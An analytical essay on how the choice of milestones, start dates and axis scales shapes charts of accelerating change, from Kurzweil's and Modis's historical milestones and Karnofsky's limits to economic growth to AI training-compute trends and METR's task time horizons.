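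Modis raised the same possibility in an afterthought. People know more about recent events, and fewer events stand out the further back they look. He thought this alone could explain the pattern in his milestones.

A good test would be to compare lists compiled in different centuries. If Schmidhuber is right, a list from 1800 should converge on about 1800, and many of its later entries should be missing from modern lists. If the acceleration is real, lists from different periods should agree on the older milestones and their spacing.

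Even if memory explains the whole chart, change may still have accelerated. The long-run estimates of population and output also show acceleration, and they don't depend on anyone's choice of milestones. Another of Kurzweil's charts, which he recommended to both Drum and Kelly, shows how long communication technologies such as the telephone and television took to reach mass use. He defines mass use as use by a quarter of the population in advanced countries. An author still has to choose which technologies to include, but the start and end of each interval are much less a matter of opinion.

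### Korotayev's hyperbola

Kurzweil described the acceleration in his charts as exponential. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, showed that it is hyperbolic. He took the canonical milestones, converted each gap into a rate by dividing one by its length, and fitted a curve that was free to choose its own singular date. The result was

milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)^1.003

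where t is the date. The exponent is so close to 1 that he dropped it. On this curve there is about one milestone per century 200 years before 2029 and one per millennium 2,000 years before it.

Kurzweil claimed that the rate of major technical change doubles every decade. At that pace, the rate would have risen about a thousandfold between 1829 and 1929, while on Korotayev's curve it only doubled. The curve's doubling time is close to ten years only around 2009. A few pages after the milestone chart, Kurzweil printed a graph of y = 1/x to explain what a mathematical singularity is. Korotayev found it odd that Kurzweil hadn't noticed that the two have the same form.

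The most recent milestones in Modis's list show how the singular date emerges. The last three columns of the table give each gap as a share of the years left before the anchor.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to next | Anchor at 1800 | Anchor at 2000 | Anchor at 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, the wheel | 4,907 | 2,470 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Democracy, city-states | 2,437 | 997 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
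| Zero, fall of Rome | 1,440 | 901 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Printing, Renaissance | 539 | 316 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Industrial revolution | 223 | 123 | – | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Modern physics, electricity | 100 | 50 | – | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | – | 0.90 | 0.57 |

With the anchor at 1800, the ratio rises to 0.93, much as in Franklin's example. With the anchor at 2000, most ratios are near a half, but the last one is 0.90. Moving the anchor to 2029 brings that ratio close to the others. Milestones from before 10,000 BCE barely affect the choice of anchor date, since moving it by 29 years changes their ratios by less than 0.3%.

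The date of the singularity therefore depends on a few recent gaps between milestones, which give different dates. If each gap is the number of years left at its start divided by 2.054, the gap that began with the industrial revolution gives a date around 2030, the gap from 1900 to 1950 gives 2003, and the gap from 1950 to 1995 gives 2042.

The fit that impressed Korotayev had an R² of 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit. But almost any list of milestones spaced roughly evenly in logarithmic time would score nearly as well. If each of 27 milestones were between 0.2 and 0.8 times as old as the one before, with the fraction chosen at random, the expected R² on logarithmic axes would be about 0.996. The exponent of 1 also follows from this spacing. So the close fit does not show that a law of nature connects the first cells with the steam engine.

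A better argument is that another list gave almost the same curve. Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow, had compiled 20 "biospheric revolutions" without knowing of Modis's work. Their original publications shared no sources, and Panov relied mostly on Russian scientists. Only one event had essentially the same name and date in both lists. Korotayev fitted the same type of curve to Panov's dates and got a constant of 1.886, an exponent of 1.01 and a singular date of 2027. He also noted that the singular dates from both lists were close to the one in the doomsday equation.

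The two lists use separate sources, which rules out copying, but they could still reflect a shared viewpoint. All the dated sources appeared between 1970 and 2004, so under Schmidhuber's account of memory we would expect both lists to produce similar curves. The constant of about 2 mostly reflects how finely each author divided history. Modis had nearly three milestones per tenfold step and Panov slightly more than two.

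Panov's singular date also depends on a debatable choice. The last revolution on his chart is the information revolution of 1950, and he ended the gap after it with the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. Multiplying that 41-year gap by 1.886 gives 77 years, and 77 years after 1950 is 2027. If he had chosen an event in 2001 instead, the date would have been 2046.

Korotayev thought 2029 was more likely to mark an inflection point, after which the pace of change would gradually slow, than an explosion of technology. The curve implies between four and five new milestones from the start of 2000 to the start of 2026, each comparable to the industrial revolution or the invention of writing. Few historians would count that many, though an author who set out to list that many probably could.

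### Modis's S-curve

Modis drew the opposite conclusion from Kurzweil using the same milestones. He defined the importance of a milestone as

importance = change introduced × years until the next milestone

and assumed that all 28 were equally important. The change that each one introduced is then inversely proportional to the gap after it. Halving the gap doubles the change. He plotted this change against the number of the milestone, from 1 to 28, instead of against time, and fitted two curves. One was an exponential. The other was the bell-shaped curve that describes the speed of growth along an S-curve, rising at first, peaking halfway and then falling.

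The two curves gave very different forecasts. On the exponential curve, each milestone brings about 2.1 times as much change as the one before, so each gap between milestones is a little under half as long as the last. Gaps that shrink by a constant factor add up to a finite time, so a curve that is exponential in the number of milestones reaches a singularity on a definite date.

| Milestone number | S-curve | Exponential |
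|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

The exponential curve predicted a milestone every six days by 2022 and infinite change less than a year later, though Modis warned that this date could easily be wrong by more than 20 years. On the S-curve, change was fastest in the mid-1990s, so people born in the 1940s would live through more change than anyone before or after them.

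The two curves fitted the past data almost equally well. The S-curve fitted slightly better, and the position of the last point favoured it, but Modis called both arguments weak. The last point is also the least reliable, because it depends on treating the internet and the sequencing of the human genome as one milestone equal to the origin of life. Modis gave more weight to the curves' forecasts of the next milestone. In 2012 he saw no obvious candidate for one in 2009, and concluded that the next was more likely to come around 2033.

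The six-day milestones did not occur on schedule. This is evidence against the exponential, but it is not decisive given the margin Modis allowed, and it falls far short of confirming the S-curve. Change could have slowed, or the original list could have exaggerated the acceleration by including too many recent events. Deciding whether a milestone has happened by 2033 will require the same judgement about importance as compiling the list did. An acquaintance told Modis that he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether anyone would remember either of them in a thousand years.

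## Karnofsky's two charts and the limits to growth

The choice of start date can shape the impression a chart of world output gives as much as the choice of events shapes a list of milestones. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On* (2021), plots the same estimates of world output twice, once from 1950 and once from 5000 BCE. He argues that growth of a few percent a year, which feels normal to everyone alive, is a brief episode in human history. His main reason doesn't depend on either chart. If the economy grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, every atom in the galaxy would have to support several economies the size of today's.

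### One series with two start dates

The chart that starts in 1950, which Karnofsky labels "Business As Usual", is a semi-log chart. World output forms a nearly straight line, and a dotted line continues it at the same slope. The chart that starts in 5000 BCE, labelled "This Can't Go On", shows a jagged line that steepens until it is almost vertical. Dotted lines branch off from it towards stagnation, explosive growth and collapse. Karnofsky describes these projections as rough and "visually suggestive", so they only illustrate the possibilities.

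He doesn't say what scale the long chart's vertical axis uses, but it is probably logarithmic too. He presents the short chart as an enlargement of the end of the long one, which makes sense only if both use the same type of scale. The long chart's jagged line also suggests a logarithmic axis. On a linear axis, all output before 1913 would lie within the lowest 4% of the chart, and the ups and downs of the ancient world would be invisible.

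If both charts are semi-log, they differ only because they start at different dates. In Roodman's series, which Karnofsky used, world output grew by an average of 3.9% a year from 1950 to 2019. Those 69 years take up only 1% of the long chart's width, so the same growth looks almost vertical. The table shows how the period after 1950 would appear on semi-log charts with five start dates. The last column compares the slope after 1950 with the average slope of the whole chart.

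| Start date | Share of width after 1950 | Share of height after 1950 | Relative slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BCE | 1% | 25% | 25 |
| 1 CE | 3% | 38% | 11 |
| 1500 | 13% | 47% | 3.5 |
| 1820 | 35% | 57% | 1.6 |
| 1950 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

If output had always grown at 3.9%, the relative slope would be 1 for every start date, so no start date would produce a bend. The bend that an early start date reveals in the long chart is therefore evidence that growth sped up, unlike the knee of a linear chart.

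On linear axes, the short chart would start at 7% of its final height and curve upward, so even fairly steady growth would look like an acceleration. The long chart would look almost like a right angle. Combining a semi-log short chart with a linear long one would be misleading, because constant growth would also appear as a straight line on the first and a sharp bend on the second.

The short chart also starts too late to show the acceleration before 1950. The long chart starts so early that the end of that acceleration is hard to see. Growth fell from 4.9% a year between 1950 and 1973 to an average of 3.4% between 1973 and 2019, but both periods fall within the last 1% of the chart's width. Karnofsky writes that the long chart shows growth accelerating dramatically and not slowing down. That is fair for the past 7,000 years as a whole, but growth has slowed over the past 70.

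Karnofsky expects a chart of scientific progress to look much the same. He cites Isaac Asimov's *Chronology of Science and Discovery*, which begins in 4 million BCE but devotes 553 of its 654 pages to the years after 1500. He concedes that reference works may favour the recent past, a problem they share with lists of milestones.

### How long growth could last

An economy that grows at a rate g for T years multiplies its size by (1 + g)^T. At 2% a year, it doubles about every 35 years, so 8,200 years contain 234 doublings:

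1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

Karnofsky estimates the number of atoms in the galaxy from a high estimate of its mass, 4.5 trillion times that of the sun. The sun weighs about 2 × 10^30 kg and a hydrogen atom about 1.67 × 10^−27 kg. Dividing the galaxy's mass by that of a hydrogen atom gives 5.4 × 10^69 atoms. The true number is probably lower, because other atoms are heavier than hydrogen. The economy would therefore need to support at least six times today's world output per atom.

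This count includes far more matter than people could reach. Nobody can travel more than 8,200 light-years in 8,200 years, while the mass estimates that Karnofsky cites cover a galaxy with a radius of about 129,000 light-years. Because travel is limited by the speed of light, the reachable volume also grows at most with the cube of time. Doubling the travel time multiplies that volume by at most eight, but an economy growing at 2% a year grows eightfold every 105 years.

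Karnofsky chose 2% as a guess for growth in the richest countries. The American economy grew by an average of 2.5% a year from 2000 to 2020 and by about 2% from 2015 to 2020. World output grows faster, partly because poorer countries are catching up. For any growth rate, the time until the economy is M times its present size is

T = ln(M) / ln(1 + g)

Setting M to 3 × 10^70 gives the following results.

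| Annual growth | Years until the economy is 3 × 10^70 times larger | Extra years if the limit is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 4,600 | 65 |
| 2% | 8,200 | 116 |
| 1% | 16,300 | 231 |
| 0.1% | 162,500 | 2,300 |

Halving the growth rate from 2% to 1% only doubles the time before the economy reaches the limit, to about 16,300 years. The size of the limit matters even less, because the time depends on its logarithm. If the economy could grow a million times larger than Karnofsky assumes, 2% growth could continue for just 700 more years.

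A similar calculation for energy gives an earlier limit. Karnofsky cites an analysis in which energy use grows by 2.3% a year, or tenfold each century. It would match the sun's output in about 1,400 years. Matching the output of all the galaxy's roughly 100 billion stars would take eleven more tenfold increases, or about 2,500 years in total, if the average star is as bright as the sun. But economic output doesn't have to grow in step with energy use. MacAskill (2020) notes in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* that the American economy grew by about 50% over twenty years without using more energy.

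### Why a limit matters

The argument that an exponential curve has no special date holds only if growth can continue forever. On a semi-log chart, a limit is a horizontal line at a fixed height. Each date is then a different number of years from when the curve reaches that line, so dates are no longer interchangeable. Kelly's argument that the singularity always looks equally near does not apply to a physical limit.

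The limit would not be visible in today's data, because on the simple S-curve it would now slow growth by only about one part in 3 × 10^70. A semi-log chart from 10,000 BCE up to the limit would cover about 75 tenfold increases, and all growth so far would account for less than five of them.

The growth rate is different. MacAskill estimates that Earth will remain habitable for about a billion years. If people survive that long and the economy grows by a factor of at most 3 × 10^70, growth can average no more than 0.000016% a year, about a twentieth of the rate Hanson estimated for hunting societies. Growth at today's rate could last for less than 0.001% of that time.

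The calculation supports the conclusion that the present growth rate is exceptional within human history, provided that history is very long. If civilisation ended in 500 years, growth might continue at 2% until then and never come close to the limit.

### Whether economic value needs matter

Hanson had made a similar argument in 2009, claiming that growth could not continue at familiar rates for ten thousand more years because people would eventually learn everything worth knowing about arranging atoms, and the speed of light would limit how many atoms they could obtain. In a reply on Econlib the same year, the economist Bryan Caplan objected that growth could continue forever in virtual reality. He argued that economics is about value, not matter. If people accept virtual goods as substitutes for real ones, a shortage of atoms need not stop them from becoming richer.

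Hanson answered in the Overcoming Bias post *Limits To Growth* with a calculation that assumed the world economy would keep doubling every 15 years, roughly its rate at the time. After 10,000 years it would be 10^200 times larger, while there are only about 10^70 atoms within a million light-years. With ten billion people alive today, each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living, or one person with a standard of living 10^140 times higher.

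To show what the second possibility means, Hanson imagined someone living at subsistence level who can either become twenty times richer for certain or gamble on becoming 10^140 times richer. He assumed that the value of income rises with its square root. The jackpot is then worth about 10^70 units, and the safe option is worth between three and four. This person would choose the gamble even if winning required rolling a 1 on each of 69 ten-sided dice. Hanson doubted that any experience could be good enough for people to accept such odds.

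Caplan responded by imagining one person who is a god in a virtual world, and asked why that person's standard of living would not be infinitely higher than ours. Hanson asked whether this person would give up half of an ordinary income for an arbitrarily small chance of playing god. For Hanson, a standard of living is only as high as people's willingness to pay for it.

The dice example depends heavily on the square root. Economists often assume instead that every doubling of income is equally valuable. On that assumption, the jackpot is only about 108 times as valuable as the safe option, so the person would need about a 1 in 108 chance of winning, slightly lower than the chance of rolling two 1s with two ten-sided dice. An astronomically high income would then not require unimaginable ecstasy, and Hanson's argument would be much weaker.

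In a follow-up, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky returns to the same objection and concedes that a single experience could in principle make the economy large enough. Someone would have to value it at 10^85 of today's dollars, or 10^71 times current annual world output. A person contains only about 10^28 atoms, so the amount of matter would not be the obstacle. But a risk-neutral person who valued their life at about a year of world output would accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of having the experience. If there were one person for every atom in the galaxy and they all took this gamble, there would be about a 90% chance that all of them died. Karnofsky admits that assuming risk neutrality is questionable.

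He also tried to find an upper bound. He supposed that the best second of someone's life was worth as much as a year of world output, and imagined a "perfect year" in which every second was that good. If every atom in the galaxy were a person having such a year, total value would be about 3 × 10^78 times today's output, which 2% annual growth would reach in roughly 9,150 years. After another 1,200 years of that growth, each person's year would have to be 20 billion times better than perfect. Karnofsky counted 3 × 10^8 seconds in a year, ten times too many, but correcting this brings the date forward by only 116 years.

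The follow-up assumes that 2% growth means 2% more of whatever people value about output. Official statistics may not measure this, especially over thousands of years. MacAskill points out that rich people today can buy many things that nobody could buy in the past, but someone who most wanted dodo meat would consider some people in the past far richer. Because the available goods change so much over several thousand years, a figure for total growth may mean very little.

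Readers of the LessWrong copy of *This Can't Go On* raised the same issue in later reviews. One thought the limits might be far higher than Karnofsky calculated, because value is not the same as consuming material resources. Another argued that the limits were already very generous, and that black hole physics restricts how much information a region of space can hold. This would limit computing but would not determine how much people could value its best output.

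Karnofsky asks what reason there is to expect 2% growth to last that long, given that the trend is only a couple of centuries old. He does not claim to have proved it impossible. If people learned how to arrange matter to produce vastly more value, he thinks they would probably approach the limit quickly instead of improving by 2% a year for thousands of years. This seems to be his most persuasive reply, because Caplan's objection shows that growth might continue without more matter but gives no reason for the rate to stay the same.

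### MacAskill on influential times

MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, used Hanson's argument to examine the philosopher Derek Parfit's claim that we live at the "hinge of history". In MacAskill's version, 10,000 years of 2% annual growth would produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. His figure implies about 10^67 atoms, several hundred times fewer than Karnofsky's estimate, but output growing at 2% a year would increase by that factor in only about 300 years.

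He defines how influential a time is as the expected good a person could do then by spending a given amount of resources directly rather than investing them. If the present is unusually influential, people who want to help future generations have a reason to spend now. Otherwise they could invest, and at a real return of 5% a year their money would grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years.

MacAskill considers rapid economic and technological progress the strongest argument that the present is unusually influential. If a few technologies, such as AI or new weapons, will determine humanity's future, people are more likely to invent one of them when progress is fast. If there is even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually high growth, there is at least a 10% chance that it falls within the 10,000 years or so around the present.

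But he doubts that we are among the most influential people who will ever live. The growth argument gives no reason to choose this century over others in the next few millennia. Fast change also makes long-term projects harder to plan, which could reduce the influence of people who care about the distant future.

MacAskill's other objections do not depend on growth. If a trillion trillion people are still to be born, the initial probability that someone alive today is among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. With far fewer future people, the initial probability might be one in 100 million, but raising it to one in ten would still take evidence that favours the claim by a factor of about ten million. He estimates that a just-significant clinical trial result provides a factor of about three. He also argues that influence has increased with knowledge. An educated European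 in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and knew nothing of most of the risks we now try to reduce. If knowledge continues to improve, later generations should be able to do more good than we can.

Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, disputes both of these objections. He points out that MacAskill's low initial probability assumes a vast future population, while many people who think this time is critical do so because humanity might soon go extinct. If there is a 10% chance that the current generation of 7.7 billion is the last, the probability of being among the million most influential people from now on is at least

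0.1 × 1,000,000 / 7,700,000,000 ≈ 1 in 77,000

That is about thirteen orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion. Mogensen also notes that the argument from increasing knowledge requires us to be more influential than everyone before us, which would itself be unlikely if we were a random sample of people.

His calculation has a parallel in the growth argument, where the rarity of today's growth depends mostly on whether civilisation survives. Suppose there is a 10% chance that civilisation ends within 8,200 years, with growth at 2% until then, and a 90% chance that it lasts a billion years. Fast growth would last for all of the future in the first case and almost none of it in the second. The expected share of the future with fast growth is therefore about 10%, even though the expected length of the future is 900 million years.

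### From eighty centuries to one

At 2% a year, the limit leaves room for about 82 more centuries of growth. Karnofsky concludes that this century will probably be among the 80 or so fastest-growing of all time. There could be more such centuries if the economy repeatedly collapsed and recovered, since the limit is on the economy's size. A collapse to a thousandth of its size, for example, would make room for another 350 years of growth at 2%.

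Being one of 82 centuries does not make this one unique. If one of them were the most important and nothing else distinguished them, the chance that it was this one would be about 1.2%. *Most Important Century*, the Cold Takes summary of Karnofsky's series on the subject, acknowledges the common objection that a radically different future may come, but more like 500 years from now. The limit does not refute this objection, because after 500 years of 2% growth the economy would be about 20,000 times larger, which is little more than four of the 70 tenfold increases available.

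To single out this century, Karnofsky needs a reason to expect much faster growth soon. Past acceleration offers some support, though he considers the historical evidence ambiguous. His main reason is AI. In his series on Cold Takes, he argues that advances this century could quickly lead to "digital people", computer simulations of people that can do the work of human minds. They could copy themselves and might run thousands or millions of times faster than a human brain. Many of them could work on building more computers and making digital people cheaper to run, so that there could be more of them.

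The limit allows about 234 doublings, whatever their speed. They would take 8,200 years at 2% growth, 234 years if the economy doubled every year, and less than 20 years if it doubled every month. The world economy has doubled between 15 and 16 times since 10,000 BCE. If AI made monthly doublings possible, most of the growth that will ever happen could fall within this century. But the limit is not evidence that such an AI will arrive in 50 years rather than 500.

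## AI training compute and task length

The best-known charts of AI progress cover years or decades rather than millennia, but the start date matters at least as much as it does in charts of world output. Most have a logarithmic vertical axis, so disputes are usually about whether and when the line changed slope.

### OpenAI's chart of training compute

Training compute is the number of calculations it takes to train an AI model. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) plotted it for 15 well-known systems on a semi-log chart, starting with AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that taught itself the board game Go, used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, and the best-fitting line showed compute doubling every 3.4 months. On a linear axis tall enough for AlphaGo Zero, Google's 2016 translation system would reach about a twentieth of the chart's height,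 and no system from 2015 or earlier would reach a thousandth.

For comparison, OpenAI calculated that compute would have grown only sevenfold at the pace of Moore's Law, with a doubling every two years. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) quotes OpenAI's original wording, which used an 18-month doubling period and gave a factor of twelve.

In 2019 OpenAI extended the chart back to 1959 and found that training compute had doubled about every two years before 2012. The line is therefore seven times steeper after 2012. OpenAI had identified four eras on the shorter chart, with changes around 2012, 2014 and 2016, but saw only two on the extended one.

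The older estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten, but this hardly affects the conclusion. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months from 1959 to 2012, it would have grown by a factor of about 10^56. AlexNet needed about 5 × 10^17 calculations, so the systems of 1959 would have had to train with far less than one calculation.

OpenAI thought the fast trend could continue for several more years, because the largest training runs used hardware worth only a few million dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. But going from $5 million to $1 trillion takes fewer than 18 doublings. At 3.4 months each, they would take five years, or about six if hardware also improved at the pace of Moore's Law.

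OpenAI presented the trend as a reason to prepare for systems far beyond those of 2018. Greg Brockman, then its chief technology officer, used it to argue that artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most tasks, might be near. Garfinkel replied in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that the same data could easily support the opposite conclusion. If the advances of those years took a 300,000-fold increase in compute, progress may slow once such increases become unaffordable.

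### More data and different breaks

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) uses data on 123 systems from 1952 to 2022. It places the first break at 2010 and a second in late 2015, when companies began to train much larger models.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | all | 21 months | 17–29 months |
| 2010–2022 | regular-scale | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 months |
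| Late 2015–2022 | large-scale | 9.9 months | 7.7–17 months |

They chose 2010 over 2012, the year of AlexNet, because by 2010 researchers were already training large neural networks on graphics chips and speech-recognition groups were starting to adopt them. The data show no sudden change at either date. Compute for all systems doubled every 5.6 months if the period starts in 2010 and every 5.7 months if it starts in 2012.

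These doubling times are longer than OpenAI's partly because the data run for several more years. In the larger dataset, compute doubled every 3.7 months from AlexNet to AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, and every 4.5 months from AlphaZero to early 2022. The first figure is close to OpenAI's. A single line fitted to both periods doubles every 5.7 months, which is slower than either part. Splitting a series can make both parts look faster than the whole because separately fitted lines don't have to meet. Here, the first line ends at 10^21 calculations in December 2017, and the second starts at 5 × 10^19, one-twentieth as high.

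Sevilla and colleagues preferred to explain the mismatch by treating large-scale systems as a separate trend. They first decided by eye which systems belonged to it, then chose a numerical threshold that selected the same ones. Because they defined large-scale systems as those that used far more compute than others of their time, the gap between the two groups is not evidence of a separate trend. Spending is better evidence, since AlphaGo Zero cost an estimated $35 million. A lower threshold would have added 12 systems to the large-scale group and lengthened its doubling time from 10.3 to 11.6 months. The growth rate is therefore fairly robust to the choice of threshold, but they said they were not confident in the distinction itself.

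Epoch AI, a research institute that Sevilla co-founded, estimated in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. That is a doubling every five to six months, close to the 2022 estimate for regular-scale systems.

### Break dates chosen after the fact

Data on a semi-log chart scatter around the trend, so somewhere in the series a few high points will follow a few low ones. A line that starts at the low points will be steep. An analyst who puts the break there after looking at the chart will find faster growth even if the underlying rate never changed. The risk is greatest at the recent end, where a few points are enough to suggest a new trend and there are no later points to check it against.

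Short periods also give unreliable slopes. For n evenly spaced points over T years, with a typical scatter of σ around the line, the standard error of the slope is roughly

σ × √(12/n) / T

Halving the period also halves the number of points, so the error is about 2.8 times as large. Searching for the best break date further raises the risk of a false alarm. If an analyst tries ten dates, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still above 5%.

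A fair test for a break compares a line that has one with a line that doesn't, and allows for the first line's extra constants. A straight line has two constants, its level and its slope. A line with one bend has four, because the analyst also has to estimate the second slope and the date of the bend. A line that can also jump at the break has five. The comparison should include a smooth curve that bends upward as well, because on such a curve every later start date gives a shorter doubling time even though there is no break.

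Better still, the analyst can fix the break date and the new growth rate, then wait for more data. OpenAI's 3.4-month trend failed a test of this kind. If it had continued for three years after 2017, the largest model of 2020 would have used about 1,500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Sevilla and colleagues cite Alex Lyzhov's finding that GPT-3, the largest model that year, used only 1.5 times as much. Compute has still grown much faster since about 2010 than before, but not at the rate OpenAI measured.

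### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures what models can do rather than the resources used to train them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced its main measure, the 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the person's working time, and the model usually finishes such tasks several times faster.

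The paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time was 196.5 days for models since 2019, 130.8 days for those since 2023 and 88.6 days for those since 2024. The longest estimated horizon was 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic had released in late November 2025. Continuing each trend from that point gives the following horizons.

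| Trend starts in | Doubling time | Early February 2026 | Late March 2026 | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 6.9 hours | 8.1 hours | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 7.9 hours | 10 hours | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 9.4 hours | 14 hours | 93 hours |

The choice of start date changes the one-year forecast almost fivefold. METR gave a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but none for the doubling time since 2024, which is based on the shortest period.

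The next measurements were above all three lines. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (2026) reports at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March. METR also corrected an error that month, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Starting the three lines from a lower point would widen the gap. But the estimates are very uncertain, and the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under 3 hours to just over 12.

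Later models provide another test of METR's suggestion that growth has been faster since 2024. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, that suggestion was based on only six data points and implied a doubling time of three to five months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 and among the last models in the original analysis, has a horizon of 60 minutes on the new tasks. Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later, which implies a doubling time of 113 days, or less than four months. At the long-run rate, the horizon would have risen to only about 157 minutes. The doubling time on the old tasks is almost the same, 115 days, so the change of tasks does not explain the acceleration. This is better evidence than the first six points, but it compares only two models, each with a wide margin of error.

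The same post forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training models by trial and error) took up a sizable share of spending on compute. *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard* reports a later METR fit that includes models up to April 2026. It gives doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023, almost the same as the January estimates.

The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. For mostly the same models, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 days with the new ones. The new tasks cut the estimated task length for one version of GPT-4 by more than half and raised it for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and therefore show a slightly different trend.

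### Horizons above 16 hours

METR estimates how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and takes the length at which it reaches 50%. In the simplest version of this calculation,

odds of success = h / d

where d is the time an expert needs for the task and h is the model's horizon. (METR's own curve can also be steeper or flatter than this.) Suppose a model attempts 31 tasks that each take an expert eight hours. If it completes 23 and fails 8, its horizon is 8 × 23/8, or 23 hours. With 25 successes the horizon would be 33 hours, and with 28 it would be 75 hours. Five more successes have more than tripled the horizon, although none of the tasks takes longer than eight hours.

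METR's January set contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them, and the rest relied on estimates. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, a few lucky runs or flawed tasks can greatly change its horizon. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The forecasts of 19, 37 and 93 hours are all above that limit, so the January tasks could not have shown which was right.

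On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

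Ramez Naam raised a related objection that month in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's data on its own research work, using the 80% horizon, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. From June to October, the horizon for OpenAI's work grew far more slowly than the extrapolations implied. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and need less background knowledge. It says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's work.

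### Linear or logarithmic task length

On a linear axis that ends at Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes, GPT-4's horizon of about 3.5 minutes is at 1% of the height and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's is at 19%, so the chart is another hockey stick. The explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* switches to a logarithmic axis because it makes the 2024 change in slope easier to see. Poleg also uses a logarithmic axis.

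*How to game the METR plot*, another LessWrong post, argues that METR's method makes a straight line on the logarithmic chart almost inevitable. Once METR assumes the shape of the success curve, a new model that solves one more task is almost certain to continue the trend. A commenter on the post thought the real problem was the logarithmic scale for task length. It felt "a bit circular" to assume this was the natural scale for ability and then find that ability rose steadily on it.

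This objection has some merit. Suppose the tasks take 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 minutes, and so on. Each additional task a model can solve then doubles its horizon, so a steady gain of one task a year appears as exponential growth. Milestones spaced evenly in logarithmic time produced a straight line on Kurzweil's chart in much the same way. But METR's method doesn't determine how many more tasks each year's models will solve. If progress had stalled after two tasks, the line would have gone flat. The commenter also pointed out that the trend covers six years and that researchers have found exponential trends with other sets of tasks.

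METR defends the exponential because it fitted METR's data on models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR rejects an S-curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, so the data can't be used to estimate a ceiling. However, most of the evidence for acceleration appeared after March 2025, so the comparison doesn't rule out that the growth rate has risen since.

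### Breaks in the capability indices

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The new rate was about 15 points a year in data up to December 2025, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. A later Epoch analysis, with data up to September 2026, found an average rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, so the faster rate seems to have continued.

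In November 2026 METR reported a further acceleration at Anthropic, after its researchers had spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main estimate, that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, so a chart of compute would not have shown the change.

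Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty. METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to the usual rate look like acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

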